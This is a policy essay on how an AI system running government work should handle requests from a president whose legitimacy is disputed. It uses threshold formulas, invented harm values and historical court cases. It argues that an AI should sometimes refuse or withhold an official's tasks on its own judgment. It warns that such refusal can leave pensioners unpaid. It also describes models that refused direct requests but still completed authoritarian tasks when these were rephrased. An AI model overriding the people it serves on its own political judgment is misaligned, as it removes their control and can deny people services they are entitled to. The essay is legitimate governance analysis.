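The differences are easier to see with requests that have less to do with keeping the president in power than the dismissal letters do. Suppose three offices of the disputed president's government ask the system for help. The pension agency wants it to send this month's payments. The interior ministry wants it to translate a new emergency curfew decree into a minority language for the public. The electoral office wants it to remove another 40,000 names from the voter roll, saying these people have died or moved away.

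| Default | Pay pensions | Translate the decree | Remove names from the roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Pays | Translates | Removes them |
| Refuse | Pays only if the exception for existing rights applies | Declines | Declines |
| Preserve | Pays under the existing rules, without new bonuses | Translates, but does not help to enforce the curfew | Leaves the roll as it was |
| Substitute | Pays if the finding favours the president, and otherwise needs a rule for essential services | Translates, and mentions the finding to the ministry and to anyone who asks | Removes them only if the finding favours the president |
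| Judge | Pays, since pensioners have a right to the money whoever won | Translates, and gives its view of whether the decree is lawful | Removes them only if it concludes that the president won and that the names are ineligible |
| Report | Summarises the dispute, and waits for someone to approve the payment | Translates, and states separately that no one has ruled | Lists the evidence about the names, and leaves the roll alone |

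Under most of the defaults the system would pay the pensions, and under most it would leave the roll alone, so the choice of default matters less here than the nature of the work. But a system that strictly refused, or that reported the matter when nobody was available to approve the payment, could leave pensioners without money for the length of a court case. A system that carried on would strike 40,000 people off the roll for a president who may have lost, possibly just before a repeat election.

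Even voter rolls need routine updates, because people die and move. US federal law requires states to finish systematic programmes to remove ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal election, although after that they may still remove individual voters who have died or who ask to be removed. An AI system could apply a similar rule without knowing anything about who holds power.

The translation is the most awkward of the three. People who cannot read the decree can still be arrested for breaking the curfew, so refusing to translate it mainly harms them. But a fluent official translation also helps the decree look normal and take effect. The system should keep anything it adds about the dispute separate from the translation, because a translation that softens the decree or comments on it would mislead readers about what the police will enforce.

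### Answering questions and taking action

The defaults differ much less when the system is only answering a question. Suppose a voter asks who the president is. The system can reply that two people claim the office, that one of them controls the ministries, and that the court has not yet ruled. It can give this answer immediately, without favouring either claimant. Refusing to answer would be worse, since it would leave the voter to rely on rumours and state television.

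An action, such as sending a payment or deleting a name, changes something for other people without a further human decision. Text that somebody else will use is harder to classify as an answer or an action. A draft dismissal letter could be called an answer, because it dismisses nobody until an official signs it. But the ministry once needed staff to write those letters, choose the successors and plan the handover, and some of them might have refused or stalled. If the system does all of this in a minute, the official's signature is the only human step left.

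It therefore makes sense to treat a draft as an action when it is ready to use against particular people. Explaining how the law lets a president dismiss governors would count as an answer, even if the official asked for it, while writing twelve finished letters with the governors' names on them would count as an action. Designers would have to use examples to settle the cases in between, such as a blank template.

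### Combining the defaults

Designers do not have to choose only one default, because the six do different jobs. Substitute supplies a finding, but it does not determine what to do once the list runs out. Carry on, refuse and preserve all govern actions. Report mostly governs what the system tells people, so it can accompany any of the others. One possible combination would handle a request in this order:

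1. Search for a ruling by the usual arbiters, and check the dates of whatever turns up.
2. If there is none, go down the published list of substitutes.
3. If they are silent too, tell the requester so and set out the evidence.
4. Continue the parts of the work that existing rules already require, and hold back the parts that would change who holds office or who can vote.
5. Send what it has held back to the people whom the designers named in advance, and keep a record that others can inspect.

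Under this arrangement, the system would give the interior ministry official an account of the dispute but would not provide the dismissal letters. The provincial payroll would go out on time. If one of the twelve governors died that week, the system could help install the deputy the law already designates, since that would keep the province running under rules that predate the election.

The system would still have to judge some narrow factual questions, such as whether a document on a court's website is genuine or whether a name on the electoral roll belongs to someone who has died. Other people can check the answers, and answering such questions is very different from deciding who won.

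Some combinations do not work. A system cannot both carry on with a request and refuse it, and if it may reorder the list of substitutes after reading their findings, it is really judging for itself. A system that combines defaults is also harder to predict than one that follows a blanket rule, which matters in a crisis. *AI character is a big deal* describes a head of state who issues an order of doubtful legality while AI systems are running military logistics, police work and communications. In one version, nobody knows how the systems will respond, and that uncertainty is destabilising as factions compete for power. In the other, constitutional scholars, military leaders and both main parties have helped to write the rules, testers have run the systems through thousands of crisis scenarios, and each faction knows beforehand which orders the systems will carry out.

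## Weighing the defaults: costs of error, reversibility and manipulation

Whoever writes rules for how AI systems handle disputes over legitimate power has to decide how much risk the systems should take. Helping a president whose claim is disputed may mean working for a usurper, while refusing may obstruct a lawful government, and which mistake is worse depends on the task the system is asked to do.

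### How sure the system needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that the president holds power illegitimately, *H* the harm of helping him if he does, and *B* the benefit lost by refusing him if he doesn't. If refusing counts as zero, helping has an expected value of (1 − p) × B − p × H. Helping is therefore better than refusing when

(1 − p) × B > p × H, or p < B / (B + H).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the medical version, which Pauker and Kassirer devised to find how probable a disease must be before treatment is worth its harms. Here, the threshold is how probable legitimacy must be before helping is worth its harms.

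The table shows the rule applied to the three requests. The values for B and H are invented, and the probabilities are those calculated earlier for a slow court, a veto and the exclusion of observers.

| Request | B | H | Threshold | Slow court (30%) | Veto (39%) | Exclusion (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay pensions | 20 | 1 | 95% | Help | Help | Help |
| Translate the decree | 10 | 10 | 50% | Help | Help | Refuse |
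| Remove names from the roll | 5 | 100 | 5% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the translation request depends on why the arbiter is silent. For the other two requests, the system can skip that question, which it could easily get wrong.

Some of these answers are more sensitive than others to the harm estimates. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B, so designers need to specify only how many times worse one mistake is than the other. At 30%, the harm of removing the names would have to fall from 100 to below 12 before the system should help. But if the harm of paying pensions were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would drop to 90.9%. The exclusion example gives 91.5% before rounding, which is just above that threshold, so the payments would stop.

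Designers should therefore be careful about what they count as harm. H is the harm of helping a usurper minus the good that the help does. Pensioners need their money under a usurper too, and if their gain outweighs whatever the payments do for him, H is negative and the system should make the payments however likely it is that he is a usurper. The same reasoning applies to translating a curfew notice for people who could be arrested because they can't read it. But every copy of a model follows the same rule, so H has to include the harm of all of them helping. Together they could do the work of a whole civil service, which would help a usurper far more than one translated notice.

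Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. The formula assumes that the probability and the values are independent, but that assumption fails in medicine when doctors use the same event, such as a new blood clot, both to define the disease and to measure the harm it does. A designer who sets H at 100 partly because this president has rigged elections before makes a similar mistake, since p should already account for his record.

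Using numbers for this at all also faces an old objection. In 1986 the American appeals judge Richard Posner proposed a similar formula for preliminary injunctions, which are court orders issued before a trial. A judge would multiply the harm of each possible mistake by its probability and choose the ruling with the smaller product. The legal scholar Linda Mullenix replied in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* that such efforts were "an abomination in theory and practice".

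Part of this objection carries over, because nobody can measure the harm of a stolen election to the nearest ten points. But a system that sometimes helps and sometimes refuses already applies a threshold it learned in training, and writing that threshold down lets people dispute it. Rough figures are also enough for a request like the voter roll, where the answer stays the same even if the values change a lot.

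Deciding whose values should count is harder. Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient weigh the harms of treatment against those of the disease, which makes sense because the same patient bears both. In a disputed election, the president's supporters mostly fear a wrongful refusal, while his opponents mostly fear wrongful help. The parties would have to agree on the weights before the vote, as they would on the list of substitute arbiters, and they may fail to.

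### Reversible steps and the cost of waiting

American judges deciding whether to grant an injunction give special weight to irreparable harm, harm that the final judgment can't put right. An AI system has the same reason to consider how much of H somebody could later undo.

Suppose the electoral office keeps the 40,000 entries and could restore them before anyone votes. H might then fall from 100 to 10, which raises the threshold to 33%. The system would now remove the names when a court is slow (30%) but not after a veto (39%), so the reason no authority has ruled now affects its decision on this request too.

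That is right only if someone will restore the names. A defeated president who controls the electoral office may prefer to leave them off, and a court as slow as Malawi's might not rule until after the repeat election. So the system should treat a step as reversible only if somebody independent of the requester can reverse it in time. It should also look for a milder version of the task where it can, such as marking the entries for review while leaving the voters on the roll.

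The system can also wait. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extends the medical rule to doctors who could order another test. A doctor withholds treatment below a lower threshold, treats above an upper one and tests in between. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to testing is waiting for the ruling.

Let *D* be the benefit lost by waiting if the president turns out to be legitimate, and assume that the ruling will be correct. Waiting then has an expected value of (1 − p) × (B − D), because the system helps a legitimate president late and never helps an illegitimate one. This is better than helping immediately when

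p > D / (D + H).

The threshold uses the earlier formula with D in place of B. If a month's delay in updating the voter roll loses 1 unit of benefit, the system should wait unless the chance of illegitimacy is below about 1%. Delaying pensions is worse because people run out of money. Suppose each week's delay loses 4 units, so the whole benefit is gone after five weeks. If the court will take 24 days, as Kenya's did after the 2017 vote, D is about 14 and the threshold is 93%, so the system should pay at once even after an exclusion. If a ruling were due in a week, the threshold would be 80%, and on these figures the system should hold the payment when the chance of illegitimacy is 91%. Most pensioners would find this absurd, which is a reason to recheck whether H is above zero.

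Usually nobody knows how long the wait will be. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a ruling in one week and a 20% chance of one in 51 weeks. The average wait of 11 weeks makes waiting look worse than it is here, because the loss on the pensions can't exceed 20. The expected loss is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20, or 7.2. The system can reduce this loss by setting a review date. If no ruling comes in the first week, it can pay then, having lost only 4.

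Waiting makes sense only if a ruling may come. When observers have been excluded from a vote, there is often nothing to wait for, because they won't publish a report on a vote they didn't see. A system that says it is waiting for their report is in effect refusing the request.

### When a late ruling contradicts the system

Sometimes the system will have helped a president who the court later finds had lost. It should then stop working on his behalf, even on half-finished tasks, and tell the people relying on that work what has changed. It shouldn't reverse his earlier acts by itself, and pensioners should keep the money already paid to them. Malawi's election law left a president's earlier acts in force after an annulment. In other countries, a court or the new government may have to decide which acts stand, and the system can help carry out those decisions.

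If the system refused and the court then upholds the president, the system should resume the work it held back, starting with the most urgent, without making him prove his case again. In either situation, it must first check that the ruling comes from an independent body. Pakistan's Supreme Court, for example, was hardly independent after General Zia replaced its chief justice.

A single later ruling against a president whom a system helped doesn't show that the threshold was wrong. If the system helps presidents it judges 30% likely to be illegitimate, about three in ten of them should turn out to be illegitimate. If later rulings go against six in ten, the estimates need correcting.

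This kind of checking requires records. For AI research inside companies, Forethought suggests letting models do some work that could serve good or bad ends, logging it, and having reviewers compare the log with the requester's official duties. This approach would suit the translation better than the voter roll, where a review after the election would come too late. Forethought also points out that government contracts often bar AI companies from keeping data, so the state would have to keep the log. It proposes treating such logs as federal records in the United States.

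### How a known default changes behaviour

So far the silence has been a given. But if the default is public, the people it affects can plan around it.

Start with a system that helps whenever there is no ruling. Let *q* be the chance, as the ruler sees it, that the arbiter would rule against him, *V* the value to him of the system's help, and *C* the cost of keeping the arbiter out, such as lost aid and foreign suspicion. If he admits the arbiter, he keeps the help with probability 1 − q. If he excludes it, he keeps the help for certain but pays C. He therefore gains from exclusion when

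q × V > C.

With V at 50 and C at 10, any ruler who sees more than a 20% chance of an adverse ruling gains by excluding the arbiter. A ruler who ran a clean election and puts the chance at 5% would let the arbiter in.

But V grows as governments hand more of their work to AI. If it reaches 300 and the cost of exclusion stays at 10, excluding observers is worthwhile at any probability above about 3%. Even an honest ruler would then keep observers out in case they made a mistake, so there would be fewer rulings and the 91% figure would no longer hold.

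A system that refuses to work until an authority rules gives the ruler the opposite incentive. He needs a favourable ruling quickly, so he has reason to invite observers and fill empty seats on the court. But his rival gains from delay. A losing candidate who expects the court to confirm the president can file on the last permitted day, call more witnesses and appeal, leaving the ministries without their AI systems until the case ends. If the default depended on the Security Council, a permanent member could paralyse a lawful government abroad with one vote. South Korea's automatic suspension of impeached officials carries a similar risk, as Han Duck-soo's 87 days out of office showed.

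Court deadlines limit how long a rival can stall. In Kenya, the Supreme Court must rule on a presidential election petition within fourteen days of filing. Designers could also require an AI system to have some independent evidence before it treats an election as disputed. Otherwise, anyone could make it refuse by paying fake observers to allege fraud.

A compromise, in which the system provides a share *s* of its help during silence, reduces both incentives without removing them. Ignoring the costs of causing a silence, the ruler prefers silence to a ruling when *s* is greater than 1 − *q*, and his rival prefers it when *s* is smaller. Both are indifferent only when *s* = 1 − *q*, but to set that share the system would have to predict the ruling, which is close to judging the dispute. A half share still helps, because in the first example, with *V* at 50 and *C* at 10, the ruler would exclude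 the arbiter only if he saw more than a 70% chance of losing, up from 20%.

Preserving the existing position works better than a flat half share because it withholds what matters most for keeping power. The ruler keeps the payroll and the hospitals, which he can't easily use against his opponents, but doesn't get new governors. A rival who stalls can't shut the hospitals, but he can hold up appointments, which gives him some reason to stall if the government badly needs to fill a post.

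### Counting silence against whoever caused it

A more ambitious remedy makes the default depend on who prevented the ruling. The system would refuse a ruler who kept the arbiter out and keep working for one whose rival was stalling, so neither side could gain by obstructing a ruling. Contract lawyers call a similar device a penalty default. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that a court fills a gap in a contract in a way that at least one party will dislike, to give the parties a reason to reveal information beforehand. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the idea, and scholars have since argued about which rules, if any, fit it.

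Courts have a longer record of drawing adverse inferences from withheld evidence. In an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

Modern American rules are more cautious. Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a party that had negligently destroyed evidence should face an adverse inference, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The revised rule, whose text e-Discovery Team reproduces, settles this for electronic records. A court may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. If the loss harmed the opponent but nobody intended it, the court may do no more than necessary to cure the harm.

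The European Court of Human Rights offers a closer parallel, because the absent party there is a government. Under Rule 44C of its *Rules of Court* (2024), judges may draw whatever inferences they consider appropriate when a party withholds evidence or fails to participate effectively. A government's refusal to take part is not in itself a reason to drop the case.

Russia tested this after 2022, when it stopped taking part in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands had brought over the war in Ukraine and the downing of flight MH17. Russia did not lose automatically, because the judges still required proof beyond reasonable doubt, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025). They relied on reports from monitoring missions, evidence Russia had submitted before it withdrew, and public statements by senior Russian officials. The Court's press release, *The Court holds Russia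 accountable for widespread and flagrant abuses* (2025), records a separate finding that Russia's "deplorable failure" to cooperate had breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges thus treated the breach separately from the merits. An AI system should likewise treat a broken commitment separately from the question of whether a vote was rigged. Such a system might even have more influence than the court on a government's decision to cooperate. Russia had already announced that it would not pay damages or enforce the court's judgments, whereas a ministry that depends on an AI system loses something as soon as the system stops.

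The main objection is that deciding why observers are absent is itself a political judgment. ODIHR blamed its absence from Georgia in 2025 on the late invitation, and JAMnews reported that ODIHR had repeatedly reminded the ruling party to send one in time. The prime minister said he had sent the invitation "to leave no question about the elections", according to Civil.ge's *GD Extends Last Minute Invitation to OSCE/ODIHR Election Observers*. The election commission's spokesperson regretted that ODIHR would stay away despite the offer, and said that nine local observer groups had registered as well as the international ones (Georgia Today's *CEC regrets OSCE/ODIHR absence but highlights active observer participation*, 2025). The speaker of parliament, Shalva Papuashvili, called ODIHR's reasons "hard to believe" because it had come to the 2008 presidential election on a month's notice (*Georgian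 speaker*, from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, 2025).

His comparison is weaker than it sounds. The 2008 vote was an early election, called less than two months ahead, so no government could have given ODIHR its usual notice. In 2025 Georgia had plenty of time. But this objection depends on a judgment about which elections are comparable, and Georgia's government would dispute it.

A published deadline would remove much of the discretion. The rule might hold that a government caused the silence if it did not invite observers twelve weeks before a scheduled vote, or within a week of calling an early one. Anyone could check the dates. The arbiter would also need duties, such as publishing its reasons for declining an invitation. Otherwise ODIHR, which has never claimed such a power, could cut off a government's AI systems by declining to observe its election.

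Dates won't settle every case. Tunisia had no Constitutional Court in 2021, and both its parties and President Saied were partly responsible. The parties are to blame if the test is who started the problem, but Saied is if the test is who gained from it. Responsibility for a veto can be just as hard to assign, since a ruler may have begged an ally for it or known nothing about it. Where there was no clear duty and no deadline for performing it, the system should preserve the existing position and leave others to assign blame.

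Even where the cause is clear, refusing all help would be too harsh. Excluding observers has already raised p, so any further penalty must be justified as a deterrent, and it should not fall on pensioners. The milder half of the American rule on lost records is a better model. The system could withhold the disputed work until the government cured the harm, for example by publishing the count from every polling station and letting citizen groups compare it with their own. The system wouldn't need to know why the government had kept observers out, and an honest government could regain the help.

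### Switching to another model

A requester who dislikes the system's answer may be able to get a different one from another model. Models differ widely in what they refuse, and some companies publish their models' weights, so a ministry can run a copy on its own computers, where the company can't withdraw it.

The official may not even need to switch. In his March 2026 test, Hall also asked models to make innocent-looking changes to software when the surrounding code made its authoritarian purpose plain. All five models complied almost every time, including the two that had resisted every direct request. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Claude Opus 4.6 added logging to a system built to give a company's critics worse answers. The interior ministry official could likewise ask for a small program that merges twelve names into a template, and a default that applies only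 when someone mentions dismissing governors would not cover that request.

Switching lowers the stakes but does not change the threshold for refusing. If a refusal has only a 40% chance of stopping the work, it prevents 40% of the expected harm and loses 40% of the expected benefit, so the balance between them stays the same.

The threshold moves only if illegitimate rulers search harder for a replacement than legitimate ones do. If a refusal stops the work 80% of the time for a legitimate president and 40% for a usurper, the threshold rises from 50% to 67% for translating the decree and from about 5% to 9% for the voter roll. The answers in the table stay the same. If every supplier accepted the work because another would do it anyway, the usurper would never have to search for a replacement.

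Refusal can also help just by causing delay. South Korea's martial law lasted only hours, and in a crisis that short, a ministry may not have time to connect another model to its personnel files. Whoever had to set it up might also object or tell a journalist. The delay would hardly matter over an eight-month court case.

Controls outside the model don't have this weakness. Forethought proposes that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that humans control and that doesn't depend on the AI behaving correctly. Similarly, an electoral roll database could reject mass deletions unless both the electoral office and an opposition representative had approved them. This check would apply whichever model had prepared the list. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but thinks one person couldn't remove some of them, such as government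 oversight.

Nothing similar would work for the dismissal letters, because a clerk can type twelve of them in an afternoon. An AI system that refuses to write them hinders the president only if the ministry has no clerks left or its clerks would also refuse.
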